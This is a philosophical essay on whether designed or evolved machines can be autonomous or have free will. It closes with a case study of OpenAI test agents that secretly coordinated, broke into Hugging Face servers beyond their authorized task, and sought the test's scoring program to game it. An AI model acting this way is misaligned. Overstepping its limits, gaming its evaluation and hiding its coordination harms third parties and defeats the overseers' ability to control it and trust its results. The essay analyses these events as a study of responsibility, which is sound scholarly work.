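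### Does each generation speed up the next?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs more than machines that help with research. Each generation has to help enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvement. Suppose that each new model makes research *a* times faster, while the next improvement of the same size takes *b* times as much work. Then

time for the next generation = time for this one × *b*/*a*.

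If the first generation takes six months, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.2, the next three generations take about 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. If the values of *a* and *b* are swapped, they take about 7.5, 9.4 and 11.7 months. AI speeds up research in every generation in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first case. So a company can truthfully report that AI has doubled the speed of its research even as its progress slows.

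METR's finding is more informative than that, because it concerns the pace of improvement itself, which rose. But a pace that doubles around one date could reflect a single step up, such as the arrival of good coding agents. In a self-sustaining process, the pace should keep rising. The two are hard to tell apart with thirteen months of scores, few models and a wide margin of error. METR did find that AI's contribution was growing, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

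*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI identifies two likely bottlenecks: computing power, which limits how many experiments researchers can run, and the tasks that are hardest to automate, which will take up more of the remaining time as agents take over the easier ones. Both would raise *b* or hold down *a*, but nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate by how much.

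### How much like evolution is this?

The argument from evolution relies on machines changing over generations as our ancestors did, through variation, inheritance and selection. Current AI systems have all three, but in different forms.

| | Natural selection | Darwin Gödel Machine | New models at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variation comes from | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | An agent that studies its own failures | Researchers and the AI agents they direct |
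| What the next generation inherits | Genes | The agent's code | Code, data, training methods and people's know-how |
| What selects | Survival and reproduction | Benchmark scores and the ability to edit code | Tests and people's decisions |
| Who set the standard | Nobody | The researchers | The companies |

Changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine are much better informed than genetic mutations. An agent that keeps damaging files can decide to write itself a better editing tool, whereas a gene doesn't mutate because predators keep catching the animal. The agent still can't tell beforehand whether the tool will help, so some changes make it worse and the system has to test every new version. The comparison with evolution therefore fits this trial and error much better than it fits the way the agent comes up with ideas.

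Inheritance also differs. Von Neumann's machine passed on only what its tape specified. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals also pass on traits they acquire in life, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Lamarck was wrong about giraffes, but a coding agent does something similar when it uses what it learned from a failed test to write code for its successor. At the companies, some of what is passed on is the staff's memory of what went wrong last time. A line of machines that depends on that memory couldn't yet continue without people, as dingoes did when they went feral.

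The nearest thing to natural selection in these experiments is the rule that a child agent must still be able to edit code. An agent that loses this ability can't have offspring, just as a sterile animal can't, and nobody needs to judge how good it is. Otherwise, selection depends mostly on benchmark scores, as it depends on the fitness function in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. At Anthropic, people even decide when one generation may start work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports the company's commitment, from 30 November 2026, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said then that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future.

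The standard for selecting agents has changed least. Agents can rewrite their tools, and in some experiments their reviewers or their way of making changes, but people still choose the tasks that define success. So the objection from programming is again weaker when applied to these machines' design than to their purposes.

The objection from programming would also be weaker when applied to machines' purposes if a line of machines chose what its successors should be good at, trained them, and continued this process without people. This is still only a possibility. Full recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense would not be enough, because a system could design and train its successor entirely by itself while judging every version by a test that people had written. It might also take great care to preserve that test.

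## Does having been designed by another rule out autonomy?

If a stranger had secretly arranged all of a woman's values, many people would hesitate to call her choices her own. A machine's makers openly do something similar, and appeals to learning and evolution have not fully answered this part of the objection from programming. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases in debates about free will and moral responsibility. The conditions they propose concern what makes a choice someone's own, so they also serve as accounts of autonomy, although a being might be autonomous without being a suitable target for blame.

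### Putnam on being an artefact

Putnam used the name "reprogramming argument" for the claim that a robot has no real character because someone could reverse its behaviour. He imagined its defender adding that a human whom surgeons had altered in this way would be "a monster". He replied that this depends on what the operation leaves intact. Putnam thought surgeons would not have created a monster if they turned a criminal into a good citizen but left him able to learn, develop and change, perhaps even back into a criminal.

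His complaint that the phonograph-record argument proves too much also applies here. If we found out that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we would ever say, both arguments would imply that we are not conscious.

Putnam was writing about consciousness, where this reply is very strong. Nothing a woman with toothache learned about her origins could show that she feels nothing. Autonomy may be different. Suppose a dentist learns that when he was twelve, his parents paid a hypnotist to give him a lifelong wish to be a dentist. He might reasonably conclude that the wish was never his own, even though he had felt it as sincerely as any other dentist. So a believer in the source condition could accept Putnam's scenario and say that we would have discovered, sadly, that we had never governed ourselves. But this answer has a serious drawback, because her confidence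 in her own autonomy would then depend on there having been no creators, which she can't check by examining how she thinks and chooses.

### Three lighthouse keepers

To test whether the past matters in this way, we need beings that differ only in their pasts. Suppose three machines keep lighthouses on three similar islands. At nine one evening they are in exactly the same internal state. Each wants to stay beside its lamp but also wants to help a small boat drifting towards the rocks. Each reflects that it would rather be a keeper that helps, and launches its dinghy. If there had been thick fog and large ships nearby, each would have stayed with the lamp.

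- A programmer wrote the first keeper line by line, including its memories of ten years on the island, and switched it on at one minute to nine.
- People trained the second keeper on its island for ten years. In the ninth year, when it could already reflect on its wishes, they adjusted its weights to strengthen its wish to help boats.
- The third keeper descends, by mutation and selection, from self-copying mechanisms that nobody made. It learned its work over ten years on the island, and came to care about boats by watching what happened to them.

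In the last two cases a supply crew visited every month and thanked the keeper or scolded it.

The coincidence is extremely unlikely but logically possible. If the keepers had a billion weights each, typing them in at one a second would take the programmer nearly 32 years of nonstop work. Because the keepers are identical at nine o'clock, any difference in their autonomy has to come from their histories. The example assumes that the keepers have wishes and can reflect on them, which nobody has shown of any real machine.

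### Frankfurt's addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account on which autonomy depends only on how a person's desires are structured now. In 1971 he distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from desires about one's own desires. Two addicts may crave a drug equally strongly. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him, so he takes the drug against his own will. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt held that this addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have stopped himself. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

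All three keepers act on the desire they want to act on, so they are equally autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Having evolved adds nothing to the third keeper's autonomy. It wouldn't make a wanton autonomous either, since many animals evolved and are probably wantons.

But a hypnotist could give someone a desire about desires just as easily as a craving. If the hypnotist made the unwilling addict glad to be an addict, Frankfurt's account implies that the drug-taking would become more the addict's own. Frankfurt accepted this sort of consequence. He pointed out that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and he thought it didn't matter whether those circumstances were natural forces or other people's deliberate designs. His position is consistent, but it implies that the dentist has no good reason to feel that anything was wrong with his wish.

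### Adding a history

Alfred Mele argued against Frankfurt's kind of view with a story about two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because, after years of reflection, she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean hires brainwashers who study Ann and, overnight, give Beth the same values. The next morning Beth works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. On Frankfurt's account, the two are equally autonomous. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she can't, in practice, shed.

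Mele's condition rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require any particular one. This gives an odd result for the keepers. The written keeper passes because it had no values or powers of judgement before it was complete, so the programmer had nothing to bypass. The trained keeper could already weigh its wishes when people strengthened one of them, bypassing its judgement. That looks much like what happened to Beth, so the trained keeper fails if it can't get rid of the wish. The evolved keeper passes because its concern for boats grew out of its own experience, but on this condition it is no better off than the written keeper.

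The result suggests that the reprogramming argument is tempting because reprogramming overrides an existing character, which building a new one doesn't do. Whether Putnam's reformed criminal passes Mele's test depends on how easily he could give up his new values if he came to doubt them.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, require a history of a particular kind. They hold that a person is responsible for an act if two things are true of the mechanism that produced it, meaning the process of deliberation or habit behind the act. It has to respond to reasons, so that it recognizes them in an intelligible pattern and would, in at least some circumstances, lead her to act differently because of them. It also has to be her own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. In a normal childhood this involves three things:

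- She comes to see that her choices have effects in the world.
- She accepts that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them.
- She bases this view of herself, in an appropriate way, on evidence.

All the keepers respond to reasons, since each would have stayed at the lamp if there had been fog. They also believe the same things about themselves, but the written keeper bases its beliefs on memories of events that never happened, so it fails the test at nine o'clock. It might pass a few months later, once it had seen boats come home because of what it did and had heard what the crew thought of it. The trained and evolved keepers have already had such experiences, so both can pass.

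On this account, a machine can be autonomous despite having a designer, and evolution does not help the evolved keeper qualify. Evolution is the history of a line of machines, while Fischer and Ravizza ask about the life of an individual. If the evolved keeper had hatched fully grown at one minute to nine, with inherited memories, it would fail just as the written keeper does. The account's weak point is the phrase "in an appropriate way", which is meant to exclude someone whose view of herself was implanted. Without a fuller explanation, the phrase may rely on the distinction between implanting and teaching that we wanted the account to provide.

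### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom thinks that such conditions don't go far enough. In his example, a man called Plum kills a man called White for personal advantage. Plum's desires about his desires are in order, as Frankfurt requires, and his reasoning responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require. He isn't acting under an irresistible impulse. In each version of the story, however, earlier causes determine his decision:

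1. Neuroscientists can affect Plum's brain at a distance. Just before he begins to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and this ensures that he decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this eventually leads to the same decision.
3. Nobody touched his brain, but his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
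4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom's argument has two premises. Plum is not responsible in the first case, and no change from one case to the next is big enough to make him responsible. It follows that he is not responsible in the fourth case, and if determinism is true, everyone is in the same position. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of our verdicts is that, in every case, causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

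One could object that the neuroscientists in the first case interrupt Plum's own thinking. Mele's zygote argument avoids this by moving the designer back to the very beginning. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. She works out from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that if she puts together a particular fertilized egg, or zygote, in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, will do so after careful deliberation, because he judges it best. Diana makes the zygote and never interferes again. The argument runs:

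1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free.

Mele's condition doesn't rule out Ernie's autonomy, because Ernie had no mind for Diana to bypass when she designed him. Ernie has also had a childhood in which to take responsibility for himself. Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, but he takes the argument very seriously and is undecided about whether freedom is compatible with determinism.

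A programmer who wrote the first keeper so that it would rescue this particular boat would be in Diana's position. The two arguments therefore apply directly to designed machines, and they matter even to someone with no interest in determinism. If their opening premises are right, at least some designed beings are not free, however well they reason.

### Was the designer the problem?

Michael McKenna recommends what he calls the hard-line reply, which is to reject the opening premise. He starts with Pereboom's fourth case and works backwards. He argues that it is far from obvious that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility for what he does. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, it is also far from obvious that Plum lacks responsibility when neuroscientists arrange his reasoning. McKenna argues only that Pereboom can't take Plum's lack of responsibility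 for granted, and doesn't claim to prove that Plum is responsible. Pereboom has replied that someone who is undecided about the fourth case should let the first one influence her, because it reveals causes we usually overlook.

On the hard-line view, being made by I. J. Good's designers or by Diana would not take away a being's autonomy, provided that the being could reflect, respond to reasons and change. All three keepers would be equally autonomous. This is easier to believe about Ernie, who grows up and deliberates as anyone does, than about a man whose reasoning changes when somebody presses a button. Even on this view, a designer's foresight can affect who deserves credit for a creation. If the programmer had worked out in advance a clever way of bringing the dinghy through the rocks, she would deserve the credit for the idea, although the decision to go might still be the keeper's.

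The other strategy, which McKenna calls the soft-line reply, is to find a difference between design and ordinary causes. The most obvious difference is continuous control. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of philosophy notes, discusses an android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf. Its programmer stays connected to it and supplies its choices from moment to moment, and Wolf concluded that it would be "only a vehicle" for the programmer's plans. The notes argue that this programmer is really an operator and that the android is like a remotely controlled submarine. If it plays a cruel trick on you, you can properly be angry with the operator. A machine that runs by itself after its programmer has gone home is not controlled in this way.

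Continuous control can't explain what is wrong with Ernie's case, if anything is, because Diana leaves him alone. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias suggest a difference from ordinary lives that would apply to him too. They propose that the source of an act is whatever the act depends on most reliably across changes in the circumstances. If Mary had lived in another town, Diana would have made a different zygote and still got the event she wanted. The event therefore depends more reliably on Diana's intention than on Ernie's deliberation. In an ordinary life, nothing in the distant past would vary with the circumstances to ensure that a person does one particular thing.

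This proposal treats the keepers differently. The written keeper is not the source of the rescue if its programmer would have kept rewriting the code until it rescued the boat, but the rescue is the keeper's own if she wrote the code without knowing what would happen that evening. The trained keeper's wish to help depends heavily on its trainers, who would have kept adjusting the weights until it had the wish, though they didn't arrange this particular decision. Nobody arranged the evolved keeper's wish or its decision. An evolutionary origin does make a difference here, because it guarantees that there was no planner.

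Pereboom answers replies that depend on other people's intentions by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance and has the same effect on Plum. If Plum still doesn't seem responsible, the designer wasn't the reason. People's intuitions about such cases are not very steady. Someone who thinks that Ernie lacks freedom might ask whether he would gain it if lightning rather than Diana had assembled the same zygote. If she says yes, she thinks that planning matters, and the evolved keeper has an advantage. The keeper has no advantage if she says no, because she then thinks that determinism is what removes Ernie's freedom.

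Developers of AI systems today know much less than Diana. They resemble the community in Pereboom's third case, since they shape tendencies by training and can't foresee most individual decisions. Unlike the community, they can later change the system's weights whenever they dislike the result.

### No freedom without indeterminism

Pereboom and many others conclude that no determined agent is free, whoever or whatever determined it. Peter van Inwagen gave the standard argument. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. We have no say over either, so we have no say over their consequences, including our acts. The view that determinism rules out free will is a minority position. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists,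 who think free will is compatible with determinism.

If van Inwagen is right, none of the three keepers is autonomous, because each one's state at nine o'clock, together with what reaches it from outside, determines what it does. The mutations in the evolved keeper's ancestry may have been truly random, but they happened long ago, and at nine o'clock it has no more alternatives than the other two.

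Robert Kane thinks that some human choices are undetermined. His example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley and is torn between stopping and going on. She tries to make both choices at once, and neither her character nor anything else settles which effort succeeds. Whichever she chooses, she has her own reasons for it, and many such choices help form the character she later acts from. Kane requires more than random numbers, because the uncertainty has to arise in a struggle between the agent's own motives. But one could build such a conflict into any of the keepers by letting radioactive decay influence it, so it would not set the evolved keeper apart from the others.

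Other philosophers believe that undetermined events are not enough for free choice. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that when someone acts freely, she herself causes the act, rather than events inside her such as her wanting something, and nothing causes her to cause it. This is called agent causation, and Bringsjord and colleagues, who devised the Lovelace Test, raise it as a requirement for machines. If a free choice requires this power, a computer whose every state follows from the one before has never made one.

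Critics of agent causation say it explains very little. C. D. Broad asked how a person, who exists all day, can cause an act at one moment rather than another if no event in her makes the difference. It is also hard to see how anyone could check who has this power. If it comes with the right internal structure, the three keepers either all have it or all lack it. If it is something extra, mutation and selection wouldn't supply it, since they only rearrange parts. And if our ancestors still acquired it as they evolved, defenders of agent causation need to explain why a line of machines couldn't.

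### Derived and original aims

The Texas A&M notes also set out an argument that being designed rules out agency. An agent must have original agency, but anything that somebody has designed and programmed has only derived agency. Every machine must have a designer and a programmer, so no machine can be an agent. In the notes' example, a paranoid man called Ted rigs up a gun with a string so that it fires when his door opens. He then builds an armed robot that recognizes his friends' faces and adds new ones when it sees him chatting with someone at the door. When the usual postman falls ill, the robot shoots his substitute. We would scrap the robot and send Ted to a secure hospital, just as we would have sent him there if the string had fired the gun.

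That verdict is surely right, but Ted's robot can only sort faces into friends and enemies. The case would be harder if the robot had wondered who the stranger was, considered what Ted would say and pulled the trigger anyway, even though Ted would have designed it just as thoroughly. So the example may only show that the robot lacks the capacities of an agent.

The notes include replies to two possible objections: a machine designed by another machine has agency that is merely derived at a further remove, and an evolved program derives its agency from whoever directs the evolution. But nobody directed the evolution of the third keeper. If it isn't a machine, the conclusion is true by definition and gives us no information about what such a thing can do. If it is a machine, the premise that every machine has a designer is false.

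Daniel Dennett challenged the contrast between derived and original purposes with a thought experiment. Someone who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to carry and protect him. He can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to form its own plans, make alliances and respond to surprises. All its purposes still derive from his. But Dennett argued that natural selection built our bodies and brains as ways of getting genes into the next generation, so our purposes derive from our genes in the same way. If derived purposes can't be real, then we have no real purposes either.

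A defender of original agency can answer that genes don't want anything. The robot serves the hibernating man's purpose, whereas a woman who decides to learn the cello isn't serving anyone else's. Probably the best account of what an evolutionary origin adds is that an evolved being's aims have causes but didn't first belong to someone else. It doesn't follow that a designed being's aims must remain its designer's, since two people can have the same aim, and a child who shares her mother's love of music doesn't love it on her mother's behalf.

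| Account | Written keeper | Trained keeper | Evolved keeper | What evolution adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: acts on the desire it wants to act on | Passes | Passes | Passes | Nothing |
| Mele: nobody bypassed its judgement to give it values it can't shed | Passes | Probably fails | Passes | Nothing the written keeper lacks |
| Fischer and Ravizza: has taken responsibility for its own way of deciding | Fails at first | Can pass | Can pass | Nothing beyond the keeper's own life |
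| McKenna's hard-line reply: design is no worse than other causes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Nothing |
| Deery and Nahmias: no planner is the more reliable source of the act | Depends on what the programmer planned | Passes for the decision, doubtful for the wish | Passes | Guarantees that there was no planner |
| Van Inwagen: not determined | Fails | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
| Chisholm: causes its acts itself | Same verdict as the others | Same verdict as the others | Same verdict as the others | Nothing by itself |
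| Original agency: aims derive from no one else | Fails | Fails | Passes, if it counts as a machine | Aims with no earlier owner |

J. J. C. Smart's appeal to machines that make machines therefore supports the case for machine autonomy only if another person's planning threatens autonomy. Much of that support would also extend to a machine that had not evolved, if its makers neither foresaw nor wanted the aim it acts on.

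### Functional free will

Some philosophers argue that AI agents already have free will, or soon could, wherever their aims came from. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, claims that agents which combine a language model with memory and planning have "functional free will". Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases: Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with abilities like those of present-day unmanned aircraft. He argues that we can understand such agents and predict what they will do only by assuming they have free will.

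He took his three conditions from Christian List, who is more cautious about existing systems but sets out the reasoning in more detail. An entity has free will, on List's view, if it meets all of these:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It has causal control, meaning that those states are what make the difference to its actions.

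List argues that even a deterministic computer can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose that a keeper could be in any of four exact digital states, two of which lead it to launch the dinghy and two to stay. Each exact state allows only one outcome. But if we describe the keeper by its wishes, all four count as "torn between the lamp and the boat", and a keeper that is torn may do either. List thinks this is the level at which we speak of choices, in people as well as machines.

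A spinning coin can also land either way if we describe it only as spinning. List can exclude the coin because it isn't an agent, but van Inwagen would hardly accept options that disappear when we describe the system in more detail. List would reply that the more detailed description changes the subject. Political scientists explain votes by what voters want and assume that the voters had a choice, without considering the atoms in their brains.

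List tests for causal control by asking what would have happened under different conditions. A committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to her raising her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. We could apply the same test to a machine's goals, but we would have to identify them first. List thinks developers have a reason to build machines that pass the test, because we can understand a machine better when its behaviour varies systematically with its goals.

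These conditions could apply to too many systems. A chess computer considers its legal moves and picks the one that scores best, and a thermostat "chooses" whether to turn on the heating. List excludes both because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choices. He says we should attribute free will to a system only when viewing it as a chooser is clearly the better explanation. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of real capacities, as the success of theories of gravity is evidence of gravity. If having free will were only a matter of which explanation worked best, a machine might lose it when somebody found a simpler way to predict its behavior.

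History plays no part in List's test, so the three keepers get the same result. He explicitly rejects the requirement that an agent control everything that shaped its personality and preferences, because no human could meet it. He also compares AI systems with corporations. Founders design a company and write its charter, yet List and others argue that it can become an agent with its own goals. Some object that chatbots do nothing until somebody prompts them. List replies that an agent may be active only some of the time, like an animal that hibernates.

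Even if all this is right, free will in List's sense is less than autonomy. His test is whether a machine chooses in light of its goals, not whether it could examine those goals and give them up. Voyager picks its own tasks in Minecraft, but under a standing instruction from its developers to discover as many different things as it can. A drone with free will in this sense might have no aim except the one its operator assigned. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier suggests a stricter use of "agent", reserving the word for systems that things can be "up to".

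*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar criticism of List, saying that he describes only functional autonomy, the flexible pursuit of fixed ends. Citing Kane, it argues that a goal that developers coded can't originate with the machine. It holds that strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, which it says current AI systems lack.

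The revision requirement is good, but it fits badly with the point about origins. Whether a machine can revise its goals depends on how it works now, so either all three keepers can do it or none can. The case for emotions rests partly on experiments about when people attribute free will to robots, which are better evidence about people's opinions than about free will. The essay's claim that List treats talk of goals and beliefs as a convenient summary is also unfair, since he argues that these states make a causal difference.

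Another criticism is that language models have no goals or beliefs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does, and that such an agent must have states that mean something to it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person has who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. They learn which words tend to follow which, and do not regard anything they produce as their own.

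He also rejects the idea that a model chooses when it gives different answers to the same question. At each step the model gives every possible next word or part of a word a score *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of option *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + … + e^(*zₙ*/*T*)),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two options, "go" with a score of 2 and "stay" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model says "go" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it says "go" 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it always does. A person can turn this dial without changing anything the model has learned about boats. Keshet is clearly right that the random draw is not what could make an answer the model's own. But a defender of List wouldn't look for the choice in the draw. She would look in whatever gave "go" the higher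 score.

Keshet also replies to compatibilists. Even they require an agent to respond to reasons, and he says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour instead. But describing a model's arithmetic doesn't rule out a true description in terms of reasons, any more than describing a person's neurons does. His example of promises is more persuasive. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. If models regularly behave like this, they lack the settled attitudes that Frankfurt's account requires, and we can't defend their autonomy by saying that their aims are their own. Researchers can test how far a given model behaves this way.

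Keshet's reasons concern how language models work, not who made them, and would count equally against an evolved machine that produced its words in the same way. The thermometer, however, gets its meaning from the people who read it, while the evolved keeper has lived among boats and rocks and no designer decided what its states are about. If those states mean anything, their meaning must come from what the keeper does with them, and the trained keeper has done the same things.

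## What follows for the agency and responsibility of advanced AI systems?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Saying that the agents acted by themselves can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for the others.

### What "by itself" can mean

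Someone who says a machine acted by itself may mean that it worked unsupervised. This is operational autonomy, and we can establish it from a record of when people intervened. A program that backs up files every night, for example, has a high degree of it.

She may mean that the machine departed from its instructions. To check this, we compare what people told it to do with what it did. A lift that stops between floors also departs from its instructions, so we need to check whether the machine registered the instruction and went against it or broke down.

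Or she may mean that the machine pursued ends of its own. This is the claim that bears on autonomy, and it is the hardest to check because a single act can serve many ends. We would need to know what the machine would have done in other circumstances, such as whether it would have carried on after finishing its task or after learning that carrying on would earn it nothing. We would also need to know whether it could have given up the aim for a good reason. Obedience doesn't rule out that a machine has its own ends, since a double agent may follow every instruction for years while pursuing hers.

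### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

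Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They took control of some of its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

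The agents worked unsupervised, many of them for days. They also departed from their instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail. METR found that agents often wrote in their working notes that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found none that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the test. These findings count heavily against Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI was "just completing a task" and may not have considered what it did to be cheating.

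To find out what the agents were trying to do, METR had an AI system read the notes of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system could list several reasons for each agent.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scores the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
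| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. METR's staff had no time to check them in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the reading. An agent's notes may also misrepresent what produced its behaviour.

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they took an interest in the scoring program because they expected it to check how they had got each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that all this effort did nothing to improve their scores.

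The mistake is evidence that the agents had something like beliefs. Something like a false belief about the test easily explains the attack, whereas the score they would really have received can't, because they could have had it days earlier. This supports Christian List's view that some AI systems are intentional agents. But the same explanation implies that nearly all of the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, so it only weakly supports the claim that they had ends of their own.

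### An attack that nobody ordered

If an order is an instruction that somebody gives, the incident refutes the claim that machines can only do what we order. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The claim still holds if an order is whatever a machine's program and input determine, because the agents did what their weights and the messages in their input led to. But in that sense, the claim gives no special reason to treat OpenAI's staff as the source of the attack, since they did not write the weights or know what the weights would lead the agents to do.

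Arthur Samuel would have had a better reply. Breaking into Hugging Face looks very much like what he called a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's aim that the agents pass a test. OpenAI's finding that it had rewarded the research model for similar conduct in training supports this reading. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing it, got hold of the original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI's reviews also showed that agents tampered with their surroundings more and more often over one of the training runs that produced the model.

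The test itself also pushed agents towards cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If the agents had simply been keen to break into things, we would expect more of those with easier tasks to have joined in, although agents that finished quickly had less time to find the board.

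So most of the conduct looks like the result of a badly specified aim. OpenAI wanted agents that solve problems honestly, but it rewarded agents that appeared to solve them. OpenAI would have rejected the derived aim at once, so Samuel's phrase fits only if "derived from" means "caused by".

The help that agents gave each other fits this explanation less well. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, to gather information for the rest, and one with most of its budget left agreed to end its run early. Many of the volunteers had written that their own attempt was already spoiled, so they gave up little by their own account. Nobody had given them the aim of helping the group. OpenAI believes that it grew out of training in which models work in teams, and that agents also picked up goals from one another. People also acquire aims from training and from their companions,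 so an aim with these origins could still be the agents' own. To judge whether it was, we would need to know whether they could examine it.

The best evidence that some AI agents could be autonomous comes from the few that considered the attack and declined, one of which called it "clearly unethical". If autonomy requires responding to reasons, these agents are better candidates for it than those that went ahead. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did. Most of the agents also ran on the same model. It refused in one run and attacked in another, depending on what it had read and on chance, so it is hard to say which response was its own. Keshet gives a similar example of a model that upholds promises in one conversation and excuses breaking them in the next.

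OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This drop suggests that the behavior depended far more on the setting than on a fixed goal.

### Who answers for a learning machine?

If the agents did not govern themselves, we can't sensibly blame them, but it may seem unfair to blame people for an attack that they neither ordered nor expected. The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make this problem unavoidable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

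1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.

Society then has to either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

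Matthias is right that developers can't always predict a system's particular acts. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July. But we often hold people responsible when they could foresee only the kind of harm. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible if it bites someone, even if he couldn't have known whom it would bite.

OpenAI had several warnings of that sort. In late May a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of the same test in which agents were again using a message board, and the staff on call advised against stopping it as unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging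 Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not use them on this test. In this case the responsibility gap is much narrower than Matthias's argument implies.

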